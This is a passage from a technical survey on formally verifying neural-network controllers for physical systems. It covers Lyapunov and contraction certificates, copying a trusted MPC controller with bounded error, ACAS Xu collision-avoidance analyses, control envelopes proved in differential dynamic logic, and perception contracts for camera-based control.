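| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.2% | 5.4% | 0.05 | 13 seconds |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | – | – | 0.12 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | – | – | 0.24 | 9.5 hours |

The neural controllers have larger invariant regions than the linear ones on all four plants for which figures are given. Verification is also much faster than with dReal, an SMT solver that many earlier studies used. dReal had not finished verifying the cart and pole after four hours. α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds to verify that the Lyapunov function decreases on the pendulum, but it stopped with numerical or internal errors on the other five plants.

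However, the time required grows quickly with the number of state variables. Going from four variables to six multiplied it by about 38, and going from six to eight by about 68. These factors are rough because the plants also differ in other ways, but Wei and colleagues describe scaling to very large systems as a fundamental open problem.

A more flexible certificate doesn't always give a larger region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared five kinds of neural certificate with a plain quadratic V on two plants with two state variables each, a pendulum and a car following a circle. Their best neural certificate has the form

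V(x) = ½·|G(x) − G(0)|²

where G is a network whose design limits how much it can stretch or shrink distances. V is then positive away from the target by construction, so the verifier only has to prove that it falls.

On the pendulum, this certificate covered 23% of the training region on average, compared with 10% for the quadratic. Ledesma Martin and Pauli then extended the verified area outwards in rings, without retraining, and the neural certificate kept its lead. On the car, the two were close at first, at 38% and 34%, but after the extension the quadratic certified more than twice the area. In a separate test on the pendulum, with one run per setting, the tightest limits on G, which keep the sublevel sets nearly round, gave the largest region.

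Training and verification together took one to six minutes on average, and 59 of the 60 runs succeeded within the 15-minute limit. These were very small problems, in which the controllers had 177 weights and constants and both plants had only two state variables.

### Quadratic constraints for linear plants

Splitting the state space becomes expensive as the number of state variables grows. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, avoid it by assuming that the plant is linear and replacing each unit of the network with an inequality. If z is the input of a ReLU and η its output, then:

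η·(z − η) ≥ 0

For a positive z, this allows any η from 0 to z. It is a looser description than the ReLU itself, but it is quadratic, like V = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix. The method looks for a P and non-negative weights λᵢ such that, for a chosen r below 1 and all values of x and η:

V(x⁺) − r²·V(x) + 2·Σ λᵢηᵢ(zᵢ − ηᵢ) ≤ 0

The sum is never negative for the real network, so V must shrink by at least the factor r² at every step. Finding P and the weights is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices that solvers handle reliably at moderate sizes. The matrices have a row for each state variable and each unit. The guarantee covers every starting state.

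Suppose the controller in the running example is a linear law with a small neural correction, u = −0.7x + 0.2·ReLU(x). Without disturbance, the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.2η, where η = ReLU(x). Since η lies between 0 and x, the next state lies between 0.5x and 0.7x, so V = x² falls to at most 49% of its value at each step.

The original controller, −0.7·ReLU(x) + 0.7·ReLU(−x), fails this test even though its loop is stable. The inequalities allow both units to output 0 at every state, in which case the plant's state would grow by a fifth at each step. Any ReLU controller without a separate linear term fails for the same reason if the plant is unstable on its own. Adding the constraints that a ReLU's output is never negative and never below its input would rule out this false case but make the problem more complicated.

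The search is convex, and therefore tractable, only when the controller is fixed. Designing the controller and P together is a nonconvex problem, so Calafiore and El Ghaoui train a controller first, test it, and retrain it if it fails. They accept a controller only if it passes this test or a separate check over a limited region.

### Contraction metrics for moving targets

A Lyapunov function usually proves convergence to one fixed target, but a drone often has to follow a path. Contraction suits this task because it brings the drone's actual trajectory closer to the planned one. The contraction metric can weight distances differently from state to state.

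Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov train one network as the controller and another as the metric, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. Contraction depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix that changes with the state. They compute a range for each entry of the matrix that covers every state in a part of the region, rather than sampling states. With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, and trying every combination of their extremes would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. A known result about such matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

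For a simulated drone with ten state variables, training and certification together took 644 seconds. Along each axis, the region allows positions within 10 metres of the centre and speeds of up to 5 metres per second. It also allows roll and pitch of up to 22.5 degrees. Within the region, the distance between trajectories halves about every seven seconds at the certified contraction rate.

This is much faster than the 9.5 hours for the robot arm with eight state variables, but it proves less, because the method doesn't yet show that the region is invariant or that the control inputs stay within limits. The distance bound applies only while the trajectories, and the shortest path between them, remain in the region. Some simulated drones left it, though they later returned.

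The guarantee is also weaker in ordinary distance than in the metric, whose weights can range from 1 to 50, so ordinary distance can grow by a factor of √50, or about seven, before it shrinks. The drone is guaranteed to stay within a distance of 1 from its planned state only if it starts within about 0.14 of it. Each additional state variable doubles the number of checks, so 20 variables would need about a million checks for each part of the region.

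### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate doesn't show that the controller is unsafe. The time may have run out, the bounds may be too loose, or V may have the wrong shape. Consider a stable plant with two state variables:

x⁺ = 0.5x + 2y

y⁺ = 0.5y

The plant moves from x = 0 and y = 1 to x = 2 and y = 0.5. The candidate V = x² + y² rises from 1 to 4.25, so it fails. But V = x² + 10y² falls from 10 to 6.5, and it also falls at every other state except the target. An engineer who tried only the first candidate might wrongly discard a good controller.

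Finding no counterexamples in step 3 of the training also does not prove that none exist, because the search follows gradients from a limited number of starting points and can miss a small region where V rises.

### How much of the state space a certificate covers

The cart-and-pole result covers 5.4% of a small box, in which the cart is within 0.9 metres of its target and the pole is within 23 degrees of upright. The percentage is low partly because even the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a box fills only 31% of it in four dimensions and 1.6% in eight. A low percentage can therefore be less alarming than it looks, but a plant that starts outside the covered part of the box still has no guarantee.

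The true region of attraction may be larger than the certified one. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air, and finds that V also falls at states outside the guaranteed region. This suggests that the controller works from more starting states than the proof covers.

Actuator limits restrict the region that any certificate can cover. In the running example without disturbance, a plant at 1.2 moves to 1.24 or further even with the maximum push of 0.2. No controller can prevent this, so adding the counterexample to the training data doesn't help, and the region has to shrink. With V = x² and a level of ρ = 0.9, the method of Li and colleagues can certify every state with |x| below about 0.95, close to the true limit of 1.

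Some of the published plants have very strong actuators. The pendulum motor in Ledesma Martin and Pauli has about eight times the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, while the motor in Wei and colleagues has about one and a half times. Their cart can be pushed with a force of 80 newtons, enough to accelerate the cart and pole together at almost four times the acceleration of gravity. A certificate for such a plant gives little assurance about a cheaper machine with a weaker motor.

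Hard limits are also a reason to use a nonlinear controller. Calafiore and El Ghaoui study the plant x⁺ = 1.5x + u, where x starts within 1 of its target at 0 and the input u can have a magnitude of at most 1. A linear law u = −kx respects this limit from every starting point only if k is at most 1, so it can at best halve x at each step. A network with two ReLU units can apply u = −1.5x near the target and an input of magnitude 1 toward the target when farther away, which brings x exactly to 0 within two steps.

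### What happens near the target

V and its decrease approach zero near the target, which makes the decrease hard to verify there. In the running example, a plant at 0.001 has V = 0.000001, and the next step reduces V by only 0.00000075. If the verifier's bounds are off by 0.000001, they can't confirm that V falls. Many methods therefore leave a small neighbourhood of the target out of the verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli acknowledge that their results then don't establish asymptotic stability.

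A lasting disturbance makes some exclusion unavoidable, such as the interval |x| ≤ 0.2 in the running example. The proof can still guarantee that the plant enters a small sublevel set around the excluded ball and stays there. That guarantee is often enough to keep a car in its lane but may be too coarse for precise work. The InnoCube satellite has to point within about one degree, or 0.017 radians, so an excluded radius of 0.2 radians would be more than ten times too large.

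### Which loop the proof describes

A guarantee with no time limit makes small modelling differences more important, because the machine may run for years. Wei and colleagues assume, as in immrax, that the controller acts continuously. Ledesma Martin and Pauli model steps of 0.05 seconds, but use the same simplified plant motion as the CLIPPER test.

The difference matters most for controllers that react strongly to small changes. Wei and colleagues allow the cart-pole controller to change its force by up to 84 newtons per unit change in the state, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state could change the force by 0.84 newtons. They suggest filtering the measurements to reduce the effect of noise, but a filter adds delay and has its own state, so the certificate would have to be checked again with the filter in the loop.

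## Can a network inherit guarantees from a trusted controller?

Many machines already have a controller that engineers trust. If a network replaces it, designers may be able to reuse the existing safety argument instead of searching for a new certificate. How much they can reuse depends on whether the trusted design provides an MPC that tolerates errors in its actions, a table with one recommended action per state, or a proof that covers a range of actions.

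### Copying error as a disturbance

When a network imitates a controller, any difference between their actions (the copying error) acts on the plant like an extra disturbance. In the running example, errors of up to 0.05 widen the smallest invariant interval from |x| ≤ 0.2 to |x| ≤ 0.3. If the plant only has to stay within 1 of its target, errors of up to 0.4 are acceptable.

Alsmeier and colleagues apply this reasoning to MPC. They choose the permitted copying error ε first and then design an MPC that tolerates it. An error of ε in the action moves the next state by at most L·ε, where L measures how strongly the plant responds to its input. The MPC allows for this by planning with tighter limits than the real ones. Its prediction for n steps ahead must keep a margin from every limit of

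rₙ = (aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1) · (L·ε + d)

where a bounds how much the distance between two states can grow in one step, and d is the largest ordinary disturbance. The MPC also keeps its own actions at least ε inside the actuator's limits. Any controller whose actions stay within ε of this MPC's then keeps the plant within its original limits and brings it close to the target.

This margin can remove a large part of the permitted range of states. In one of their examples, a simulated drone moves vertically with a thrust between −30 and 30 newtons and a permitted copying error of 3 newtons. Here a is 1.05, so the margin grows to about 9.4 after 29 steps, which removes 31% of the permitted range of altitudes and 37% of the permitted range of speeds. A larger ε makes the network easier to train but leaves the MPC less room to plan, and if the margin is too large, the MPC may find no plan.

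### From training error to a bound everywhere

The copying error has to stay below ε at every state the plant can reach, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that. Suppose a network in the running example copies −0.7x perfectly except between 0.9 and 1, where its action is too high by 0.6. Its average error over evenly spread states from −1 to 1 is only 0.03, but a plant at 1 can move to 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.2, which is outside its limit. A network that is wrong by 0.05 everywhere is safe, even though its average error is higher.

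Training measures the error only at the training states, so Alsmeier and colleagues limit how much it can grow between them. Let L_MPC and L_NN be the steepest rates at which the MPC's action and the network's action change with the state. If a state lies within δ of a training state, the two actions can drift apart by at most (L_MPC + L_NN)·δ in between. With an error of at most ε_D at the training states, the error stays below ε everywhere if every state has a training state within

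δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

In the running example, the original law has a slope of 0.7. Suppose the network's slope is at most 0.8 and it matches the law to within 0.01 at the training states. For an error bound of 0.05, δ is 0.04/1.5, or about 0.027, so 38 evenly spaced training states cover the range from −1 to 1. With four state variables, a grid with the same spacing has 38⁴, or about two million, states.

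For the chemical reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues allowed a copying error of 0.05, a tenth of the actuator's range, and a training error of 0.01. They estimated the MPC's steepest slope at 3.15 and kept the network's below 3.5 by adjusting its weights during training. Together, these values give a δ of 0.006, which is why they used 6.4 million training states. Over 16,000 control steps from 100 new starting states, the largest copying error was 0.00086, almost 60 times smaller than allowed, and no trajectory broke a limit.

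The theorem is rigorous, but its application to the reactor depends on estimates. The limit on the network's slope follows from the weights, but the MPC's slope was estimated from 10,000 sampled states and may be steeper between them. The trained network's error at the training states was at most 0.0014 instead of the permitted 0.01, so the error bound still holds for an MPC slope of up to about 4.6, nearly 50% above the estimate. The formula also requires each state and its nearby training state to lie in the same smooth region of the MPC's control law, which close spacing doesn't ensure. The region in which the MPC can operate safely is also a numerical estimate.

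### An insulin controller without a bound on its error

Developers can also copy an MPC carefully without proving a bound. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) did this with the University of Virginia's insulin-dosing algorithm for type 1 diabetes. They simulated 4.5 million patient-days and recorded about 1.3 billion states, each paired with the MPC's dose. Most of these pairs were nearly identical, because patients are usually in ordinary conditions. A network trained on all of them would be less accurate in rare states than in common ones.

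Their algorithm goes through the pairs one by one and keeps a pair only if it is far enough from every pair it has already kept. The distance between pairs i and j takes both the states x and the doses u into account:

J = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ Sₓ (xᵢ − xⱼ) + S_u (uᵢ − uⱼ)²

The last term keeps more examples where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot. Without it, the dose at a discarded state could differ from the dose at the nearest retained state by as much as 303, when permitted doses span 1,000. A strong dose term reduced the largest difference to 6.45 but increased the dataset from 11.7 to 21.8 million pairs. Networks trained on the filtered data were about four times as accurate as those trained on the raw data.

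The resulting network takes 41 KB of storage and about 1 KB of working memory. A conventional solver for the same MPC needs at least 110 KB of working memory, and the MPC took 180 times as long as the network to compute a dose. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed two of the networks into clinical trials under an investigational exemption. According to Castillo and colleagues, this was the first time a neural network had delivered insulin to humans.

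Their filter resembles the coverage condition for the reactor, but it measures differences only among simulated states, and they measured the network's own error on test data. They also checked whether further simulations still added new states. The filter rejected 98% of the states from the last 50 simulations at its coarsest resolution and 76% at its finest, so about one state in four was still new at the finest resolution. A proof by coverage looks infeasible because the dose depends on eight numbers, and a grid with 38 values for each would have over four trillion states.

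There is no proof that the MPC keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL, so even a perfect copy would not inherit one. The MPC treats that limit as a soft constraint, penalizing predicted glucose below it without ruling it out. It also makes its predictions with a linear approximation of the patient's metabolism around 120 mg/dL. The evidence for the network's safety therefore has to be mainly clinical, as it is for the MPC.

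### What the ACAS Xu networks took over from their table

Copying error is harder to treat as a small disturbance when the controller chooses among a few advisories, because a small error in the scores can change which advisory is chosen. The ACAS Xu networks estimate a score for each advisory, and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. If every estimate is within ε of the table's score, the network is guaranteed to choose the same advisory as the table only where the table's two lowest scores differ by more than 2ε.

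If a network that compresses the table swaps two advisories with nearly equal scores, that single error should do little harm. But each score holds only if the aircraft follows the table's best advice from then on. If the network makes another error a second later, that condition fails, and several small losses can add up to a dangerous sequence of turns.

The table is also not a safety proof. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, describe how designers compute such tables, using rewards instead of costs, so that a higher score is better. The score Q of advisory a in state s is the immediate reward R plus the expected score of the best advisory in the next state s′:

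Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability of each next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The reward includes a high penalty for a near-collision and smaller ones for alerts, so an optimal table can accept a small risk of collision to avoid many alerts. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that an earlier analysis found the original proposal for ACAS X, the family that includes ACAS Xu, to be unsafe. A network that copied an unsafe table exactly would also be unsafe.

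The compressed version of the ACAS Xu table consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, one of the first solvers for ReLU networks, and used it to prove properties of the networks alone, such as the rule about turning away from an intruder straight ahead. In 2020, Clavière and colleagues added the aircraft's motion by computing reachable sets for the whole loop. Their analysis could prove individual encounters safe, but Katz and colleagues point out that it assumed no uncertainty in the aircraft's motion.

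By 2022, as Teuber and colleagues recount, several papers had proved network-level properties of the ACAS X networks. That year, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions and found encounters in which the networks cause one. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the problem manageable. Teuber and colleagues object that such an analysis covers only a substitute for the real system. This would be a serious problem for a safety proof, but it matters much less for the collisions, because Bak and Tran refined the grid until the original networks also caused collisions without rounding.

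Results for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend, also vary with the encounter. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, tools verified the system for some initial climb rates and falsified it for others. Its networks therefore have guarantees only for particular encounters.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

An analysis of worst cases marks an encounter as unsafe even if a near-collision requires a very unlikely series of pilot responses. The designers of the table used probabilities, and Katz and colleagues hold the network to the same kind of standard. Their method computes an upper bound on the probability of a near-collision from every state:

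1. Divide the range of states into cells, and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give somewhere in each cell.
2. Set the probability to 1 in cells that contain a near-collision and to 0 everywhere else.
3. For each possible advisory in a cell, find the cells that each response of the pilot and the intruder could lead to, and take the worst one.
4. Weight those worst values by the probabilities of the responses, and give the cell the result for its worst advisory.
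5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle.

In their model, a pilot told to climb accelerates upwards at a third of gravity 50% of the time, upwards at half of gravity 30% of the time, and downwards 20% of the time. Suppose the upward responses lead to cells with a probability of 0 and the downward response leads to a cell with a probability of 0.1. The bound for "climb" is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the network might also advise "do not climb" somewhere in the starting cell, and the bound for that advisory is 0.05, the starting cell's bound is the larger of the two, 0.05.

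The pilot responds to the previous advisory instead of the current one, which represents a one-second delay. The intruder is equally likely to keep its vertical speed or to accelerate up or down at an eighth of gravity.

Large cells make the bound too pessimistic, while small cells take longer to check. Katz and colleagues start with one cell and split it only where the network could give more than one advisory. To call the verifier less often, they first evaluate the network at a cell's corners. If the advisories there differ, the cell needs splitting anyway, and the pattern of differences indicates in which direction. For nine VerticalCAS networks with four inputs and five layers of 25 units each, this took about 11 minutes. They estimate that uniformly small cells would have taken almost four and a half hours. During step 5, they also split cells whose possible next cells have very different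 probabilities.

The bound depends on the assumed probabilities and no longer applies if real pilots move in the wrong direction more than 20% of the time. The number of cells can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method cannot be used for networks that take camera images as input.

### Checking a network against a proved envelope

A network doesn't have to imitate one controller if engineers know a whole set of safe actions. In the running example, with disturbances of up to 0.1 and a limit of 1, an action is safe if it would bring the plant to within 0.9 of the target without a disturbance:

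−0.9 ≤ 1.2x + u ≤ 0.9

A rule like this, which gives the permitted actions at each state, is called a control envelope. At x = 1, it permits any action from −2.1 to −0.3, whereas a network that copies −0.7x with errors of up to 0.4 has to stay between −1.1 and −0.3. A network that only has to stay within the envelope can use the wider range to save energy or make the ride smoother.

To check a network N, a verifier replaces u with N(x) and tests the inequality for every x from −1 to 1. If it holds, every step that starts in this interval also ends in it, so a plant that starts there stays safe forever. The inequality is a network-level property, so checking it involves no trajectories. The unstable controller u = −2.3x fails the test at x = 1, where it would move the plant to −1.1.

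For realistic plants, proving the envelope itself is the difficult part. Teuber and colleagues use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. A safety theorem in this logic has the form

start → [(controller; plant)*] safe

The guarantee is that if the starting condition holds, the safety condition holds after any number of rounds of the controller acting and the plant responding. The proof uses an invariant set, as in the running example. The proof can also cover the motion between control decisions, even if the differential equations have no exact solution and the controller acts at irregular intervals.

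Their method, VerSAILLE, starts from such a proof. An existing technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the permitted actions. VerSAILLE then requires, for every state x:

x is in the invariant set → N(x) is a permitted action

Teuber and colleagues prove that a network that passes this check inherits the envelope's safety theorem. The plant is analyzed only once, so after retraining, only the network check must be repeated.

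### Solving the curved conditions

Real envelopes contain curves, such as a car's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. They also contain many alternatives, such as "brake, or keep the current speed if the gap is large enough". Most network verifiers accept only straight-line conditions in a fixed format, so Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to translate between envelopes and this format.

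Mosaic encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap. Each region gets one list of forbidden outputs, so the verifier doesn't have to reanalyse the region for every condition. For one set of collision-avoidance networks, Mosaic produced about 19,000 separate questions, while a naive translation could have produced up to 39 trillion.

The straight lines are only approximate, so some apparent violations may be false. Mosaic checks each one exactly with an SMT solver. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so the solver can use a simple formula for the network on the piece around each apparent violation and test the original curved condition there. Given enough time, Mosaic either proves the condition or finds every region that contains a real violation.

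Teuber and colleagues first applied the method to a car approaching the car ahead. In the first version of their paper, a network with four layers of 64 units chose an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of its inputs. They retrained it, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the check succeeded except at distances of at most 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

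Of four reachability tools tried on a tiny part of the same problem, only NNV proved anything. It took 711 seconds to show that the car is safe for a tenth of a second. The envelope check took 70 seconds for a set of states about 11,000 times larger, and its guarantee has no time limit. The 70 seconds don't include proving the envelope. The model is also much easier than real traffic, because the car ahead always drives at a constant speed.

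### Eight collision-avoidance networks

Envelope proofs already existed for vertical collision avoidance, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse one. They checked eight networks, each with six layers of 45 units and used after a different previous advisory. They considered intruders flying level, up to 8,000 feet above or below the aircraft, with a near-collision 6 to 40 seconds away. The check doesn't cover decisions to give no advisory.

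| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
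| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

Listing every unsafe region took most of the time. Finding the first violation took between two and a half minutes and just under an hour and a half. In one encounter, the network changes the aircraft's advisory from a climb to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, and six seconds later the two aircraft nearly collide.

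The two successful checks don't make the whole system safe. As soon as one of those networks advises a descent at 1,500 feet per minute, a network that failed its check makes the next decision. The two results also hold only for level flight, since both networks gave unsafe advice when the intruder was climbing or descending. For "do not climb", straight-line approximations alone would have left false violations, so the proof needed Mosaic's exact step.

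### A car controller that passed its tests

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a network that follows another car in a single lane and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. Here the car ahead may change its acceleration at any time. With KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, they proved an envelope based on where the two cars would stop if both braked. Before every decision, the following car's stopping point has to be at least a car's length L behind that of the car ahead:

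x₁ + v₁²/(2b₁) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2b₂)

Here x₁ and v₁ are the following car's position and speed, b₁ is the braking it can always achieve, and b₂ is the hardest the car ahead can brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, both brake at 5 m/s², and the controller acts once a second. The envelope permits braking at any gap longer than one car length. Keeping the current speed requires an extra 30 metres, the distance the car covers before the controller acts again. Accelerating at 5 m/s² requires an extra 65 metres, because the car covers 32.5 metres in that second and its stopping distance grows from 90 to 122.5 metres.

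The first network failed the check. In 3.6 hours, the tool found 14,917 regions in which the network broke the envelope. Prebet and colleagues ran simulations starting from these regions and got 538 crashes with the simulator's normal drivers and 3,593 when the car ahead made an emergency stop. Braking would have prevented all 538. The simulated drivers rarely brake hard, so the network's training included few emergencies.

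They trained a second network on many more emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs in which the car ahead braked hard. But the check found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced 4,852 crashes with normal drivers and 8,713 with emergency stops. The test runs had evidently started from too narrow a range of situations. Teuber and colleagues found a similar problem in an airship controller, which performed very well on average but was vulnerable to unlikely gusts in large parts of its input space.

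### When the guarantee doesn't carry over

An inherited proof applies only if the network's output has the same meaning in the machine as in the model. In the car study's specification, "brake" slows the car, but in the simulator's original setup it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate. Prebet and colleagues had to change this setting and train new networks before the envelope applied.

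The simulator also treated time differently from the model. From 221 of the starting states, the car crashed even when it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time steps were too coarse. With finer steps, braking immediately avoided a crash, but in almost all of these cases the network's own choice of action still led to one. Prebet and colleagues attribute such differences to errors in the simulator because a written specification supported their model, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model could be wrong.

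A network can also fail an envelope check and still be safe in use. Suppose a network in the running example applies −0.7x within 0.6 of the target and nothing beyond that. It fails the check for |x| ≤ 1, because a plant at 1 would drift to at least 1.1. But a plant that starts within 0.6 of the target is within 0.4 after one step, so it never reaches the states where the network does nothing. Repeating the check with |x| ≤ 0.6 as the invariant set would prove this. Engineers should therefore check where the violations lie and whether the plant can reach those states before they retrain or discard the network.

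## What changes when a camera supplies the state?

A safety proof usually assumes that the controller receives the exact state, but a camera and a perception module supply only an estimate. In the running example, if the controller receives x + e instead of x, the loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x − 0.7e + w, so the controller's gain of 0.7 turns the estimation error e into an extra disturbance. If |e| ≤ 0.1, this adds at most 0.07 per step to the existing disturbance, which is at most 0.1. The smallest invariant interval then grows from |x| ≤ 0.2 to |x| ≤ 0.34, since 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.34.

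Wang and colleagues give the same calculation for linear plants with several state variables:

X⁺ = (A + BK)·X ⊕ (−BK)·[−η, η] ⊕ E·W

X is the set of possible states now, and X⁺ is the set one step later. A describes how the plant moves on its own, B describes the effect of the action, and K contains the controller's gains. η is the largest estimation error, E·W covers the disturbances, and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of another. In the running example, A + BK is 0.5 and BK is −0.7.

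### The controller decides which errors matter

If the controller uses u = −1.2x instead, the next state is −1.2e + w. Each error has a larger immediate effect, but none of the old offset carries over, so the invariant interval for errors of up to 0.1 shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.22. With a limit of 1, this controller tolerates errors of up to 0.75, compared with about 0.57 for the original. A weaker controller, u = −0.3x, multiplies each error by only 0.3 but removes offsets so slowly that its invariant interval for the same errors is |x| ≤ 1.3, which exceeds the limit.

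The direction of an error also matters. With the original controller and a plant at x = 1, the next state stays within the limit for any error from −0.57 to 2. The controller pushes back too little when the reading is too low and harder than necessary when it is too high. At the target, the next state stays within the limit for errors of up to 1.29 in either direction.

Persistent errors do more damage than errors that cancel out. Without disturbance, a constant error of 0.1 moves the plant's resting point to −0.14, but an error that alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, which has the same average size, moves the plant by less than 0.05. A dirty lens is therefore worse than random pixel noise, even if both get the same score on a test set.

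### Training perception to avoid dangerous errors

Ordinary training penalises an error according to its size, whatever its effect on the plant. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, added a second penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ·ρ(s, e)

Here ρ(s, e) estimates the future cost of making the error e in state s with a given controller, and λ sets its weight. ρ is calculated from the distribution of future costs, with the perception module modeled as a random source of errors. It can be the average over all outcomes or over only the worst ones. Averaging only the worst outcomes is more cautious when the real errors may differ from the assumed ones.

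In one example, a controller must use camera images to keep a pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. If the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, the controller still pushes it towards upright when the reading is 0.4, but doesn't push when the reading is 0. With noisy images, the extra penalty raised the mean time before the pendulum failed from 234 to 492 steps, out of a maximum of 500.

The same function helps choose which training images to collect. Corso and colleagues favour images of states where the worst perception error is much riskier than no error. States from which the pendulum will fall whatever the controller does get little weight, because a more accurate reading can't prevent the fall. With 50 training examples, the system lasted a mean of 152 steps before failure when the data were evenly spread, and the full 500 steps in every trial when the data were chosen by risk.

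They then trained a network to detect other aircraft for a collision-avoidance system. The most valuable images came from encounters with just enough time left to avoid a collision. In 1,000 simulated encounters that would all have ended in a near-collision without a manoeuvre, choosing training data by risk reduced near-collisions by 33%, and adding the new penalty increased the reduction to 37%. The penalty alone helped only slightly.

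Corso and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives no safety guarantee. The evidence for it consists of averages over simulations. The risk function is specific to one controller and one assumed pattern of errors, so engineers who retune the controller have to recalculate which errors are dangerous.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which readings the perception module may produce at each true state. At x = 1 in the running example, the contract could allow any reading from 0.43 to 3. A proof then covers every reading the contract allows and doesn't require an analysis of the perception network. Testing has to show that the network's readings stay within the contract.

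An early version of this approach came from Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*. They start with an invariant that the controller maintains when its readings are perfect, and construct the contract from it:

1. Divide the states into cells.
2. In each cell, run the perception module on labelled images and fit a linear formula that predicts its typical reading from the true value. This captures any systematic bias.
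3. Use an optimiser to find the reading closest to this prediction that would break the invariant from some state in the cell.
4. Allow every reading that is closer to the prediction than that one.

The test case was a simulated electric car driving at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide. LaneNet, a large lane-detection network, turned colour images of 512 by 256 pixels into the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. Computing the contract took about 20 minutes for the finest division, into 160 cells. The program-analysis tool CBMC then checked the contract together with the C code of the controller and the plant model.

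To test the network, Hsieh and colleagues collected at least 300 images per cell and counted how many readings met the contract. In several of the finest cells, over 90% of readings met it. With 300 images, the true share in a cell is, with 90% confidence, no more than about six percentage points below the measured share. Shares were higher when the test used only one type of road, because the readings varied less.

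The network scored worst near the centre of the lane, even though the car is safest there. The cause was the invariant, which required the car's deviation never to increase. In the running example without disturbance, the same requirement at x = 0.01 would forbid any reading that is too low by more than about 0.007, although an error a hundred times larger would keep the plant within 1 of its target. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the deviation stay below a fixed limit, the low scores at the centre disappeared. The remaining low scores were for cars near the edge of the permitted range and pointing outwards, where mistakes are dangerous. A poor score can therefore mean that the requirement is too strict, and engineers should check this before they retrain the network.

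The proof covers the controller, the plant model and all permitted readings, but the link to the real perception module is statistical. The car's controller acts ten times a second, so with a score of 90%, on average one reading per second could fall outside the contract. Such a reading may do no harm, but the proof doesn't cover it, so the score is not the probability of a safe journey. The test images came from a simulator with three types of road and two lighting conditions, spread evenly over the states, and a real journey has a different mix. Rain or worn lane markings can lower the true share of readings within the contract, even if the contract stays the same.

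*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic aircraft landing, relates perception contracts to assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the proof for one component relies on a stated assumption about another. It notes that other researchers had derived the weakest such assumption directly from the requirement on the whole system. Checking the assumption is still the weak point. Miao and colleagues, whose 2026 method corrects perception while the car is driving, also rely on data to check that the perception module meets its contract, because the module depends on the environment in ways too complex to analyse.

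### Controllers that allow for a range of states

A running controller receives a reading but not the true state, so it needs an estimate of which states could have produced that reading. In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) estimate this set of states with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They train a controller and a barrier function together so that the action chosen for a reading is safe for every state in the set.

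In the running example, if the reading is 0.9 and the error is at most 0.1, the true state is between 0.8 and 1. Any action from −1.86 to −0.3 keeps all of these states within the limit. If the state were known to be exactly 0.9, any action from −1.98 to −0.18 would be safe. A larger error narrows the range further. Once errors can exceed 0.75, some readings leave no action that is safe for every possible state, so no controller that uses only the latest reading can guarantee safety.

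When training fails at some readings, the algorithm collects more data there. Most of the new data comes from states near the edge of the safe set, because a rough estimate is enough in the middle. In simulations of a car on a marked course, a cart and pole, and a car keeping its lane, 58 to 85% of runs from difficult starting states left the safe set within ten seconds when the controller ignored the uncertainty. The new method lowered these percentages.

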